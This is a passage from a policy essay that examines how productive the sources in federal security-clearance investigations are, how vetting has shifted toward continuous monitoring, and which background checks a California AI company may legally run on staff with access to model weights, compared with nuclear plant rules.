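| Minor derogatory information | 7,500 | 6 | 207 |
| Major derogatory information | 1,816 | 92 | 239 |

The one unfavorable decision in a "clean" case concerned a man who was married to a foreign national and was seeking access to especially restricted intelligence. The analysts were therefore good at recognizing clean files. Clearing only those files would have saved just about $500,000 a year, however, because adjudicators already decided them quickly. Including the minor cases raised the estimated saving to $6 million.

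The test covered about a month, so clearing both groups without an adjudicator would have lost roughly 84 unfavorable decisions a year and saved about $70,000 for each one lost. The number lost could be higher, since adjudicators were still waiting for information in 223 of these cases. Crawford and Riedel thought the saving was worth the risk. They recommended waiting two years for a computer system that could do the sorting, which they expected to save up to $7.2 million a year.

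Their figures also give reason for caution in applying the phasing trial's results to first-time applicants. Analysts found major derogatory information in 19 percent of SSBIs and 13 percent of Top Secret reinvestigations. Adjudicators decided against 1.3 percent of people in SSBIs and 0.4 percent in reinvestigations. First-time applicants would probably need a second phase more often, and a missed problem would be more likely to affect the decision.

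The government's eVetting service now adjudicates less complex cases automatically, without a manual review. By June 2026, 39 of the 68 agencies expected to use it had adopted it, according to the Performance Accountability Council. The council reports that the service lets people start work weeks sooner, but not how many of the automatic approvals an adjudicator would have rejected. The 1995 test measured this by having adjudicators review every case.

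DCSA is also experimenting with AI. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes a DCSA official who describes using it to make "little tiny decisions" that then go to a human. If a person reviews each decision, the risk depends partly on whether that person still reads the underlying file. "Months to hours" can't describe the whole process yet, because the average initial High Tier investigation took 82 days that quarter.

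Preliminary decisions are another form of staging. An agency checks the "high yield" sources first and may let the applicant start work while the rest of the investigation continues. In the quarter that ended in June 2026, these decisions took an average of 24 days for High Tier jobs and 11 days for Moderate Tier jobs. The full High Tier process had averaged 148 days in the previous quarter.

Unlike phasing, this method still includes every check. The risk is in giving someone access before the results arrive, and the 2017 figures on interim clearances show that later checks sometimes reveal disqualifying problems. An agency can limit that risk by withholding its most valuable information from new employees until the investigation is complete.

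### From phased reinvestigations to continuous vetting

Phasing continued after the trial. A DCSA chart lists a phased periodic reinvestigation and the full SSBI-PR as options before the 2012 standards, and matches both to the later Tier 5R. Officials also considered bigger cuts to first-time investigations. ClearanceJobs (2009) described proposed standards for Top Secret access that would have eliminated routine interviews with neighbors, educational references, former spouses and some employment references. Investigators would have followed up only on specific issues.

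The proposal went well beyond what the trial had tested. It covered people who had never been investigated, and it dropped former spouses, whom the trial had kept in the first phase. In Carney's study, former spouses were the standard witnesses most likely to reveal something the subject had hidden.

The five-tier standards of 2012 included rules for expanding an investigation when an issue appeared. ClearanceJobs calls these "Expandable Focused Investigation" models. Investigations for moderate-risk public trust jobs now add an interview when an issue appears, according to DCSA's *Case Types & Forms*.

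The current standards date from May 17, 2022. The government's *Trusted Workforce Policy Index* lists them as a "risk-management approach to investigations" and says the text is "to be posted soon". Without the text, outsiders can't tell which witnesses a High Tier investigation must include or how many years it must cover.

The Interior Business Center's *Three Tier Investigative Model* shows that the new Moderate Tier combines moderate-risk public trust jobs with Secret access. Under the old rules, applicants in these two groups could undergo different investigations. One set of checks now has to suit both, but the tier chart doesn't show whether either group faces more or less fieldwork than before.

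The FBI became the first agency approved to use the new standards in April 2026, almost four years after the standards themselves were approved. Four other agencies were seeking approval, and all investigating agencies are supposed to offer the new investigations by the end of September 2027. Because DCSA handles about 95 percent of federal investigations, the FBI's change can affect only a small share of applicants.

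GAO found that the average time for initial Top Secret clearances increased from fiscal year 2022 to 2025. According to the council's figures, High Tier times then fell from 205 days in the first quarter of fiscal year 2026 to 148 in the second.

The biggest change affects people who already have clearances. At the end of June 2026, DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions. It had scheduled only 73 that quarter, down from 7,716 in the second quarter of fiscal year 2025. Continuous vetting has replaced reinvestigations, and cleared people also update their questionnaires every five years. These are the latest figures available in early December 2026, since the council's most recent quarterly report covers the period ending in June.

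Continuous vetting can reveal an arrest much sooner than a phased or full reinvestigation, but it also removes far more routine fieldwork than the 2003 trial did. Investigators in the trial still interviewed every subject and a current supervisor or coworker, and PERSEREC's 2001 study found that the subject interview was one of the three most productive sources. Under continuous vetting, an investigator may never speak to the engineer again unless a record, a report or her own form raises a concern.

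The trial's finding of about 1 percent missed therefore doesn't apply to the new system. To get a comparable figure, DCSA could conduct the old interviews with several hundred randomly chosen people who had no alerts and count what the new system had missed. The council's report contains no such test.

Even basic figures on the alerts are hard to find. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that in September 2026 contractors were asking DCSA for data on how it manages and resolves alerts, and that the agency was gathering more information in response.

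## What a ranking of sources leaves out

The yield studies give agencies some reason to drop their least productive checks, or to use them only when something else has raised a concern. But an overall yield figure gives a foreign spouse, a drug habit and an unpaid bill equal weight. It also includes only the problems that investigators found, using the methods and rules of their time.

### Different sources find different problems

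The DCI Security Committee's 1980 survey classified the 409 problems in cases resolved against the subject and recorded which groups of sources had reported each one. More than one group could report the same problem. These are the main types:

| Type of problem | Number | Subject interview | Polygraph | Federal files | Employers, police and credit | Schools, neighbors and references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
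| Drugs or alcohol | 124 | 31 | 53 | 25 | 38 | 38 |
| Irresponsibility | 66 | 5 | 4 | 11 | 49 | 19 |
| Dishonesty | 45 | 6 | 7 | 12 | 34 | 10 |
| Finances | 37 | 15 | 2 | 13 | 28 | 14 |
| Immoral conduct | 34 | 3 | 20 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Other crime | 20 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 14 | 4 |
| Mental or emotional problems | 16 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 13 |
| Foreign connections | 16 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 0 | 4 |

Employers, police and credit bureaus reported 49 of the 66 instances of irresponsibility, a category that ranged from poor judgment to draft evasion, and were the only sources for 30 of them. Subjects revealed only 9, as few people describe themselves as irresponsible and irresponsibility is hard for an investigator to ask about. But subjects revealed 11 of the 16 foreign connections, in interviews or polygraph examinations. Employers, police and credit bureaus revealed none, so an agency that relied only on that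 group, which had the highest total, would have missed all 16.

Subjects were also unusually honest about foreign connections. Those whom no agency had investigated before admitted them at about twice the average rate for all problems and lied about them roughly a tenth as often. But most had little reason to hide them. Of the 106 connections that the survey recorded in all cases, 81 were foreign spouses or relatives abroad whom the agency thought unlikely to become a means of pressure. Someone working with a foreign intelligence service would have strong reason to hide it, but the survey recorded no espionage, so it can't show which source would reveal that.

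Subjects supplied only 24 percent of the financial information in these cases, but that figure is a share of all reports. If the subject, a credit bureau and an employer all mention the same debt, the subject is credited with only a third of the information. Subjects gave information about 17 of the 37 financial problems, or 46 percent, which is close to their 43 percent for problems of every kind. When they left out financial problems, it was usually because nobody had asked. Among people with no previous investigation, interviewers had failed to ask about financial problems 2.6 times as often as about the average problem.

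A later PERSEREC study, *Sources of Information and Issues Leading to Clearance Revocations* (Fischer and Morgan, 2002), reviewed 864 Defense Department clearance revocations from fiscal year 1998. It recorded what first raised the concern in each case and which sources supported each reason for the revocation.

The best source again depended on the problem. Police reports and local agency checks were especially useful for crime and alcohol abuse, creditors for debt, medical records for mental problems, and urine tests for drugs. At least 23 sources contributed information about criminal conduct, and 17 about drug use. Fischer and Morgan saw this variety as a reason to consult many sources.

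The source that first raised a concern also depended on where the person worked. Among enlisted personnel, it was a drug test in 17 percent of cases and a report of a crime or a prosecution in 31 percent. Among contractors' employees, each figure was about 1 percent. Contractors' cases more often began with a special investigation, which usually meant that somebody had already made an allegation, although the files didn't always show who. The military tests its members for drugs and hears about many of their arrests, but a contractor may do neither, so a source can rank highly because an organisation uses it constantly.

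Fischer and Morgan found neighbors and former spouses "virtually nonproductive" and questioned whether looking for them was worth the money. In Carney's study, however, former spouses were the witnesses most likely to reveal something the subject had concealed. The findings differ partly because Carney counted how often former spouses revealed a problem when interviewed, while Fischer and Morgan counted how often revocation files mentioned them, without knowing how many had been interviewed.

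The adjudicators' files also normally lacked the investigators' reports, so witnesses interviewed during an investigation would not show up as sources. If a former spouse revealed a drinking problem during a periodic reinvestigation, the researchers credited the reinvestigation, not the spouse. Some official statements of reasons cited "unnamed sources". The study is good evidence that neighbors and former spouses seldom alert the government between investigations, but weak evidence against interviewing them during one.

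### Problems that no source found

A yield study can't count a problem that nobody reported. The DCI Security Committee acknowledged this in both its pilot and its 1980 survey, and in the pilot it criticized the assumption in earlier studies that investigators had found everything relevant.

The overlap between two sources can give a rough idea of how much both missed. Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch and count how many are marked. If half are, the first catch probably included about half the fish in the lake.

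In the 1980 survey, police checks alone revealed adverse information in 272 cases, FBI fingerprint searches alone did so in 15, and both did so in 49. The fingerprint searches therefore revealed something in 64 cases, and the police had information in 49 of those, or 77 percent. Suppose the police also had information in 77 percent of all the cases where there was something to find. They had it in 321 cases, so the total would be about 419. Police and fingerprints together found 336, which leaves about 83 that both missed. The shortcut is:

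**Cases both sources missed = cases found only by the first × cases found only by the second ÷ cases found by both**

This gives 272 × 15 ÷ 49, or about 83. The number is only an illustration, because the smallest group has so few cases that chance alone could easily move the result by 50 in either direction. The subject or a witness may also have revealed some of the same offenses, so the result doesn't mean that 83 people with criminal records got clearances.

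The bigger problem is that the method works only if the two sources are independent, meaning that the police are equally likely to have a record whether or not the FBI has one. They aren't, because the FBI gets its fingerprints from police. The estimate is too low because a serious arrest is likely to appear in both sets of files, while an offense that ends in a citation may be barely recorded in either.

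An invented example shows how far off the formula can be. Suppose 200 applicants have serious arrests, of which the police report 80 percent and the FBI 50 percent. Another 200 have minor arrests, of which the police report 40 percent and the FBI none. Of these applicants, 160 would appear only in police records, 20 only in FBI records, and 80 in both. The formula would estimate that both sources missed 40 people, when they missed 140.

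Other kinds of dependence make the estimate too high. The FBI's files include arrests in places that local checks don't cover, which reduces the overlap between the two. The calculation also leaves out offenses that nobody reported to the police.

The survey's data also allow a partial test of the method. Records alone revealed 579 adverse items, witnesses alone revealed 379, and both revealed 205. If records and witnesses revealed items independently, both would have missed about 1,070 more. Another 567 items came from other sources, such as the subject, the polygraph or federal files, so at least half of the predicted items existed. The other 500 or so may be problems that no one found, or they may not exist.

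This estimate could also be wrong in either direction. Investigators who found a suspicious record often looked for witnesses to confirm it, which increased the overlap and made the estimate too low. But witnesses and records also tend to reveal different problems, which reduced the overlap and made the estimate too high. The survey doesn't show which effect was larger.

The figures on drug use are more direct evidence that investigations missed a great deal. The drug categories together accounted for less than 7 percent of the survey's cases. The working group compared this with one agency's study of several thousand cases, which put the figure at 46 percent. At that rate, about 2,400 of the survey's 5,204 subjects would have had a history of drug use, but the survey recorded fewer than 370.

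The working group blamed uneven interviewing, though the agency's subjects may also have been different. Much of the missing drug use was probably experimentation that would not have affected the decision. Still, all but a few agencies had barely looked for drug use, and the gap is so large that no comparison of the survey's sources can show which one reveals it best.

### How checks affect applicants

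A check can be useful even if it never reveals anything, because it may make applicants more candid or keep people with serious problems from applying. The yield studies leave out people who were deterred from applying. And when applicants admit something because they expect a police check, the studies count that as evidence that the check added nothing.

The effect on candor could be large. In Carney's study, local agencies revealed an undisclosed issue in 33 cases and one the subject had already disclosed in 267. If one in eight of those 267 subjects disclosed the issue only because they expected a police check, dropping the check would lose the issues in about 33 more cases, and its real contribution would be about twice what the study found.

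The 1980 survey provides some evidence that people are more honest about things they expect investigators to discover. People who had not been investigated before admitted crimes at about 1.5 times the average rate and lied about them half as often as average. They lied about dishonesty, which included theft, fraud and cheating, about 1.5 times as often as average. The working group noted that they were especially likely to do so when there was no record of the dishonesty.

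Shame could explain the same pattern. Many of the crimes were traffic offenses and misdemeanors, which are less embarrassing than stealing from an employer. Drug use also seems to contradict the theory, because subjects admitted it at 1.4 times the average rate and lied about it less than average, even though it often leaves no record. But the survey probably exaggerates how honest people were about problems only they knew about, since someone who used drugs alone and lied about it successfully would not appear in the data.

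Even less evidence exists on whether investigations discourage people from applying. The survey's working group saw "some suggestion" that they did but had no way to measure the effect. It thought that deterrence, as well as the jobs' unusual qualifications, might explain why police and fingerprint checks revealed so little at several agencies, and the data fit either explanation.

Checks don't deter everyone who knows about them. Service members know that the military tests for drugs, yet 17 percent of the enlisted clearance revocations in Fischer and Morgan's study began with a drug test. That figure doesn't measure how many others avoided drugs because of the tests.

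An agency could run an experiment to measure how the certainty of a police check affects applicants' honesty. It could tell a randomly chosen half of its applicants that it will ask the police about them, and tell the rest, truthfully, that it asks about only some applicants. If the first group disclosed more arrests, the difference would show the size of the effect. None of the yield studies tried this, since they all reviewed past investigations.

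If the effect turned out to be substantial, an agency might still be able to run fewer checks. Choosing applicants at random for a police check would preserve some of the incentive to be honest, as long as nobody could predict who would be chosen. But the agency would miss whatever a check would have revealed about the applicants it skipped.

### Incomplete and invented fieldwork

Neighbors may seem to know very little because the investigator asked them few questions. Yield studies normally count a hurried doorstep conversation and a careful hour-long interview each as one contact.

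Some required interviews may never have happened. In 1980, the rules required agencies to interview developed references for access to especially restricted intelligence. In the survey, 104 of the 2,213 cases involving this access had no interview with a developed reference on record. At one agency, 13 percent of these cases had none.

The survey also suggests that talking to fewer people turns up less adverse information. In investigations meant to cover five years, agencies checked residences in 1,887 cases but developed references in only 355. These investigations revealed less adverse information than their share of all cases would predict, and the working group thought the lack of developed references explained it. Some of the difference may instead be because the agencies that relied on short investigations had different applicants.

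The records were far less complete in 2008. GAO examined investigations for about 3,500 initial Top Secret clearances that the Defense Department decided that July. It estimated that 87 percent of OPM's reports lacked required documentation, according to Nextgov's *While security clearances speed up, quality lags, GAO says* (2009). Government Executive's *Defense personnel security clearance information is incomplete, GAO says* (2009) adds that employment verification was the document most often missing and that 12 percent of cases had no personal interview. At that rate, roughly 420 people would have received a decision without the interview, which is one of the most productive parts of the investigation.

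A document may be missing because the investigator skipped the check, the employer refused to answer, or someone failed to put the reply in the file. A researcher who assumed that every required check had taken place would therefore underestimate the checks' yield. Counting only documented checks would avoid that error, but could bias the result if investigators documented their findings more carefully when they found a problem.

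GAO had included the Defense Department's clearance program on its list of high-risk government programs since 2005, partly because of incomplete paperwork, according to its *DOD Personnel Clearances* (2009). In testimony that year, GAO also said that the executive branch's annual reports to Congress from 2006 to 2009 contained little information about quality, although the 2009 report proposed ways to measure it.

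Federal prosecutors have convicted background investigators who reported interviews they never conducted. An investigator who invents an interview with a neighbor will probably write that the neighbor had nothing bad to say, because an allegation would create more work and might lead someone to call the neighbor. In a yield study, each invented interview would look like a real one that revealed nothing.

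But fraud alone can't explain why neighbors rank so low. In Carney's sample, neighbors yielded undisclosed information 2.3 percent of the time, compared with 5.6 percent for colleagues. For fraud to account for that gap, nearly 60 percent of the neighbor interviews would have to have been fake, even if every colleague interview was real. Superficial interviews are a more plausible explanation, but neither Carney's study nor the 1980 survey measured how thorough the interviews were.

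What a source reports can depend as much on whether anyone asks as on what the source knows. Coworkers provided about 1 percent of the source references in Fischer and Morgan's revocation files, although colleagues were among the best witnesses in Carney's study. Investigators question coworkers during a regular investigation, but between investigations a coworker usually has to decide to report a colleague without being asked. According to earlier PERSEREC research summarized by Dickerhoof and colleagues, people may stay silent because they are close to the person, are unsure whether the problem is serious, value loyalty to the group or have learned not to "snitch".

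DCSA checks its investigators' work partly by mailing a survey each month to a random sample of the people they say they interviewed, according to its *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing. The survey covers how the investigator behaved and what they discussed, so the answers can expose an invented interview or an inaccurate report. If an investigator comes under suspicion, the agency's inspector general sends surveys to more of that investigator's sources.

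DCSA planned to send about 35,300 surveys a year, roughly 20,000 fewer than before. It conducts more than two million investigations a year, or about 57 for every survey, and many investigations involve several sources. Replies are voluntary. Each survey costs the government about $5, including processing time, which is much less than an interview costs. DCSA doesn't publish the results, so outsiders can't use them to estimate how often interviews are inadequate or invented.

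### Changes in the rules

A source's usefulness also depends on what adjudicators consider disqualifying. The 1980 survey included 23 findings of homosexual conduct, which is no longer grounds for denial. Removing them would affect the polygraph most. Even if all 20 of the polygraph's findings of immoral conduct concerned homosexuality, it would still have contributed to 73 of the remaining 386 items, or 19 percent, down from 23 percent, and its place in the ranking would hardly change.

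The old standard also influenced the survey's recommendations. The working group argued for reinvestigating cleared people, partly because reinvestigations revealed homosexual activity as well as drug use and crime. Among people who had passed an earlier full investigation but later received an unfavorable decision, homosexual activity accounted for 9 of the 78 adverse items. The other 69 would still support the argument, but an agency today could not expect to find quite as many adverse items.

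Rules can change a source's ranking even if people's behavior stays the same. In 1987, subjects themselves were the source in 2 to 12 percent of Army and Air Force revocations, depending on the group. In 1998, they accounted for 16 to 19 percent of the source references across the Defense Department. The two studies counted sources differently, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Fischer and Morgan attribute the subject's new prominence to a rule change that required subject interviews in Top Secret investigations and reinvestigations.

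The list of official reasons had changed too. The guidelines in force in 1987 had no category for personal conduct, which includes lying and unreliable behavior. By 1998, it accounted for 16 percent of the reasons in contractors' cases and about a quarter in the other groups. But adjudicators almost always cited it alongside a more specific problem, such as drug use. If an employee hid a drug habit from investigators, the government could now record two reasons instead of one. A source that revealed the habit would then seem more productive than before, even though it had provided the same information.

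### Denials and prevented harm

Counting denials also doesn't show how much harm they prevented, because no one can observe what the denied applicants would have done with access. Very few of them would probably have become spies, even if they were unusually risky. If one in 1,000 would have stolen secrets, a rate invented for illustration, the 254 unfavorable decisions in the 1980 survey would have prevented about a quarter of one theft. Denials can also prevent more common problems, such as carelessness with documents.

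PERSEREC's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offenses through 2015. Many had passed an investigation. Of those who began between 1990 and 2007, about 37 percent had no clearance for access to classified information, so nearly two-thirds apparently did.

This is good evidence that passing an investigation doesn't make a person safe, but it doesn't show that investigations are useless. People with clearances have far more secrets to sell, so they would make up much of any list of spies even if investigations screened out most dangerous applicants. The study also includes only spies the authorities identified. To measure the benefit of investigations, a researcher would need to know how many people would have become spies without them.

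Herbig found a growing share without clearances among the 67 offenders who began in 1990 or later. A wider definition of espionage may explain part of this. The study included leaks, illegal exports and the theft of trade secrets, which an engineer at a private company can steal without a clearance. Traditional spying for a foreign government fell from about 95 percent of offenders before 1990 to 78 percent afterwards.

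The motives of these offenders also differ from the problems that dominate denials and revocations. Money was a motive for 28 percent of the recent group, compared with 41 and 45 percent in the two earlier groups. The next most common motive was divided loyalties, at 22 percent, followed by resentment and a desire to please someone. About 68 percent received no payment, so a search for unexplained wealth would probably have found nothing on them.

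Only 4 of the 1,856 major reasons for the revocations Fischer and Morgan studied concerned foreign influence or foreign preference, and none concerned allegiance to the United States. Most concerned drugs, crime, money or personal conduct. A ranking based on those decisions mostly shows which sources are good for finding ordinary misconduct. Such misconduct may make someone easier to recruit, but the same sources could easily miss an employee with a clean record who sympathizes with another country.

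Problems can also develop long after the first investigation. Fischer and Morgan cite Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for the Soviet Union and Russia. People often argue that the agency should have acted on Ames's heavy drinking early enough to limit the damage. A check when he was hired could not have revealed drinking that became serious later, though a supervisor might have noticed it.

Finding a problem is also not enough if the agency responds slowly. In the 1998 cases, the average time between the first report and the letter revoking a clearance was 7.6 months for contractor employees, 11.3 for enlisted personnel, 11.7 for civilian employees and 14.5 for officers. The military usually suspended access after the first serious report, but civilians could sometimes keep theirs during an investigation. In a yield study, the revocation would count as a success for the source even if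 the employee had copied files during those months.

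## Which checks a private AI company may run

An AI company can't order a Top Secret investigation to protect its own secrets, because a federal agency has to sponsor each person and a private company's unreleased model isn't normally classified. The company must run its own checks or hire a firm to run them. US employers may generally run any check that no law forbids, so most components of a federal investigation are still available. But an AI company usually can't search FBI records or screen applicants with a polygraph, and California, where several of the largest AI companies are based, limits many of the other checks.

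### Consent, notice and disputes

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) governs most background checks that an employer buys from an outside firm, including those unrelated to credit. Suppose the engineer applies for a job that would let her copy an AI company's model weights. The FTC, which enforces the act, tells employers to notify her in a separate document that they may use a background check, and to get her written permission. The permission can cover her whole time at the company if the form says so clearly.

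Before a company rejects an applicant because of something in a background report, it must send her a copy of the report and a summary of her rights. She might then point out that an arrest in the report was of someone else with her name. If the company still rejects her, it must tell her which firm supplied the report and how to dispute it.

The text of the law, in govinfo's *Permissible purposes of consumer reports*, lets federal agencies and departments skip the advance warning in some national security investigations, for example if it would compromise classified information. Private companies don't get this exception, so a company that suspects an applicant of working for a foreign intelligence service must still show her the report before rejecting her because of it. When an employer hires a firm to investigate suspected misconduct by a current employee, the FCRA only requires the employer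 to provide a summary after taking action.

Extra rules apply if the firm interviews people about the engineer's character or way of life. According to govinfo's *Disclosure of investigative consumer reports*, she must receive written notice within three days of the company's request for the report, and she can ask what the investigation will cover. The firm can report negative information from a neighbor or friend only if it has taken reasonable steps to confirm it with someone who has independent, direct knowledge, or if the neighbor or friend is the best possible source. A second witness who only confirms the first one's story may therefore make it possible for the firm to report it.

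The FCRA mostly doesn't apply if the company's own security staff call the engineer's former supervisor. California closes part of this gap by generally requiring employers that collect public records themselves, such as court files, to give the applicant a copy within seven days.

California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act also covers outside reports on a person's character or reputation even if nobody conducted an interview. The law firm Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025) cites a 2018 California Supreme Court ruling that a single report can fall under both this act and the state's separate credit-reporting law, in which case the employer must comply with both. A badly written consent form could violate the investigative-reports act, and an applicant who sues individually over a violation can recover at least $10,000.

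### Credit reports and the trade secret exception

The California Legislature's *AB 22* (2011) barred employers from using credit reports in hiring and other employment decisions, except for certain positions, including managers, law enforcement officers and people who can transfer the employer's money. According to CalChamber's *Obtaining Applicant and Employee Credit Report*, having the job title of manager isn't enough to qualify for the exception, because the person must meet the state's legal test for an executive.

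AI companies are more likely to rely on the exception for jobs with access to confidential or proprietary information, including trade secrets. The text on FindLaw, a legal reference site, requires that the information have economic value because competitors don't know it and that the company make reasonable efforts to keep it secret.

Unreleased model weights should meet the first condition easily. Whether they meet the second depends on the company's security. If every employee can download the weights, the company may have trouble showing that it tried to keep them secret. Weights it has published can't justify a credit check, although secret training methods might. The exception also depends on the position, so a company that checks its researchers' credit can't automatically check its receptionists'.

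The company must also give the engineer a notice that identifies the exception and the source of the report. According to a Boston University form for California applicants, the notice must include a box she can check to get a free copy of the report. The notice is a small burden for a type of report that revealed more undisclosed problems than any other source in Carney's study.

### Criminal records without the FBI

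The FBI shares its fingerprint records mainly with government agencies. It usually searches them for a private employer's job applicants only if a federal statute, or a state statute that the US Attorney General has approved, authorizes the search. Such laws cover certain jobs in banks, schools and nuclear plants, among others, but none appears to cover AI developers.

Nuclear research reactors are an example of how an industry can get access to FBI fingerprint checks. Between 2002 and 2004, reactor operators voluntarily introduced background checks. Some used FBI fingerprint checks and others used state or local police checks, depending partly on local restrictions such as university rules, according to a notice in the Federal Register. In 2005, Congress extended an existing fingerprinting law for power plants to cover research reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses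 both, then wrote a rule requiring the FBI check before anyone could enter a research reactor unescorted. The rule was set to take effect in November 2012 (NRC, 2012).

The statute reproduced in OpenJurist's *Fingerprinting for criminal history record checks* requires employers to send fingerprints to the Attorney General through the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and to pay for the search. An AI company would need a similar law to run this check, and probably an agency to forward the fingerprints.

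The engineer could request her own FBI record, but an employer that asks her to do so to get around the restrictions may violate state law. California, for example, makes it a misdemeanor to ask someone to obtain a copy of her own state criminal record.

Most employers buy a commercial search instead. The search firm typically looks for the engineer's name in court records from the places she has lived, and in databases compiled from courts, prisons and sex offender registries. It can miss a case in a county it didn't search, as well as most police calls that never led to a court case. It can also confuse two people with the same name, because it doesn't compare fingerprints. In 2021, a California appeals court made such mix-ups harder to avoid by ruling that courts may not let the public search their electronic criminal indexes by birth date.

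The FCRA generally bars reporting firms from including arrests more than seven years old, but sets no age limit on convictions. The limit on arrests doesn't apply to jobs that pay at least $75,000 a year, which would include most AI engineers. California has no such exception. Reporting firms there generally can't include convictions more than seven years old, or arrests without a conviction unless the case is still pending. A California company therefore can't buy the ten-year criminal search that a federal investigator would run.

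California's Fair Chance Act requires most employers to make a conditional job offer before asking about convictions. If they then want to withdraw the offer because of a conviction, they must consider how serious the offense was, how long ago it happened and how it relates to the job. The applicant gets at least five business days to respond before the company decides. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the applicant could also challenge a policy that disproportionately excludes people of their race or national origin, unless the policy is related to the job and necessary for the business.

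California employers also can't ask applicants about past cannabis use or penalize most of them for using it outside work. Jobs that require a federal background investigation are exempt, but a company's own vetting program doesn't count as one. A company can read applicants' public posts online, but California law bars it from asking for their social media passwords.

### Polygraphs and medical questions

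The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring or even suggesting a lie detector test. The ban also covers voice stress analyzers and similar devices used to judge honesty. Government agencies are exempt, and some of them can test their contractors' employees. Another exemption lets certain security companies test applicants for guard jobs at places such as nuclear plants.

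The polygraph exemption most relevant to an AI company applies only after an incident such as theft or industrial espionage, so a general worry about spies doesn't qualify. When investigating a theft of model weights, the company can ask an employee to take a polygraph if she had access to the weights and it reasonably suspects that she was involved. It must explain its grounds in writing, and it can't fire her solely because of the result or because she refuses.

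The Americans with Disabilities Act bars employers from asking about disabilities or requiring a medical examination before making a job offer. Under Equal Employment Opportunity Commission guidance, a psychological test counts as medical if it is designed to reveal a mental disorder, but not if it measures only traits such as honesty.

Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, the company can require a medical or psychological examination after a conditional offer if it requires one of everyone entering the same kind of job. It must keep the results confidential. If it withdraws an offer because of a disability, it must show that its reason is related to the job and necessary for the business. For existing employees, the examination itself must meet that standard, so repeating it every few years is harder to justify. A test for illegal drugs doesn't count as a medical examination under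 the act.

These rules bar some questions that federal investigators routinely ask. An investigator can ask the engineer's friends about her emotional health, but an AI company would take a legal risk by asking them the same thing before offering her a job.

### Citizenship and national origin

Federal adjudicators can consider an applicant's relatives abroad under the foreign influence guideline. A private company has much less freedom to do so, because Title VII prohibits employers with at least 15 employees from discriminating based on national origin. If an AI company refused to hire anyone with parents in China, that policy would mainly exclude people of Chinese origin and would probably lead to a lawsuit.

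Title VII's national security exception applies only to jobs subject to security requirements under a federal statute or executive order. A company can't qualify a job for the exception by writing its own security policy.

The Immigration and Nationality Act bars most employers with at least four employees from rejecting people because of their citizenship status. It protects US citizens, most permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum. An employer can limit a job to citizens if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. People on temporary work visas don't have the same protection under the act, but Title VII still protects them from national-origin discrimination, and an older civil rights law may protect them further.

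Export controls may require a company to get a license before it shares controlled technology with certain foreign nationals, even inside the United States, so the company may need to ask about citizenship. In 2023, the Justice Department advised employers to keep those questions separate from hiring and warned that export rules don't allow them to reserve jobs for citizens.

Even identity checks can create legal risk. The FBI has suggested asking remote workers for a passport or several identity documents. But when an employer verifies that someone may legally work in the United States, the employee chooses which of the acceptable documents to show. Demanding more documents from people who seem foreign is illegal. An identity check that is separate from this process and the same for everyone carries less risk.

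A company can still ask every applicant about outside jobs, payments from foreign governments and attempts to obtain confidential information. These questions are about what a person has done or agreed to do rather than where her family comes from.

### How nuclear plants vet their workers

Nuclear power plants are the closest comparison to AI companies because private companies run most of them and do their own vetting under federal rules. The rules cover anyone who enters the protected parts of a plant without an escort, as well as people who could affect its safety or security electronically, even from another location. An AI company faces a similar problem with engineers who can access its model weights remotely.

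The process for a first-time applicant, in eCFR's *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*, the online text of 10 CFR 73.56 as of July 2026, is as follows:

1. The applicant signs a consent form and discloses her personal history. If she withdraws her consent, her application ends and other plants can find out.
2. The plant verifies her Social Security number and, if she is a foreign national, her immigration status.
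3. It checks her last three years of employment. For the most recent year it must contact every employer, however short the job. For the two years before that, it needs only the employer she worked for longest in each month.
4. It reviews her full credit history. If she has lived abroad and has less than seven years of US credit history, it must try to get information from the other country.
5. It interviews references, who can't be close relatives or members of her household.
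6. It obtains her FBI criminal record.
7. A licensed psychologist or psychiatrist assesses her with a standardized test. She also has a clinical interview if the results raise concerns or if her job is critical to safety or security.

If a former employer doesn't respond within three business days, the plant records this and finds another source. It can collect employment information by telephone or email. A reviewing official then decides whether the applicant is trustworthy and reliable. The official can reject the applicant as soon as disqualifying information appears, but can't approve them until every step is complete.

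Under the rule on FBI records, 10 CFR 73.57 (eCFR, *Requirements for criminal history records checks of individuals granted unescorted access*), the plant can't reject someone solely because the FBI reports an arrest that ended in dismissal or acquittal, or one more than a year old with no recorded outcome. It must also show the person the record and give them at least ten days to begin a challenge. These limits protect people from incomplete records, but they also make other evidence more important. A plant that knew only of Aaron Alexis's arrest and the dismissed charges could not have rejected him without something more, like the missing police report.

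The nuclear process is much narrower than the old Top Secret investigation in some respects and broader in others:

| Check | SSBI | Nuclear plant | AI company in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview with the applicant | By an investigator | Clinical interview for some | Allowed, with limits on questions |
| Employers | Up to ten years | Three years | Allowed |
| References | Listed and developed | Required, but not specifically developed ones | Allowed |
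| Neighbors and former spouses | Yes | Not required | Allowed |
| FBI fingerprint search | Yes | Yes | Generally unavailable |
| Local criminal records | Police and courts | Not required for most workers | Mainly court records, after an offer |
| Credit report | Yes | Yes | Only for certain jobs |
| Psychological assessment | At some agencies | Yes | After an offer, with conditions |
| Polygraph | At some agencies | Not required | Banned for screening |

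The nuclear rule also doesn't require detailed questions about foreign contacts or the searches of defense and intelligence files that a Top Secret investigation can include. It requires a plant to verify education only if the applicant claims to have been studying instead of working.

Vetting continues after the plant grants access. Workers must learn to recognize worrying behavior, pass an exam on it and report what they see. They must also report their own arrests promptly. Supervisors review them every year, and the plant updates their criminal and credit checks at least every five years. For people in the most sensitive jobs, including network administrators, the plant updates these checks every three years and repeats the psychological assessment every five. At least every 31 days, managers must also reapprove the list of people who can enter each vital area.

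If one plant rejects a person, she can't enter another, even with an escort, unless she completes the full process there. She has a right to know why she was rejected and to an independent review by managers. AI companies have no comparable system for sharing such decisions, and a private blacklist could expose them to lawsuits.

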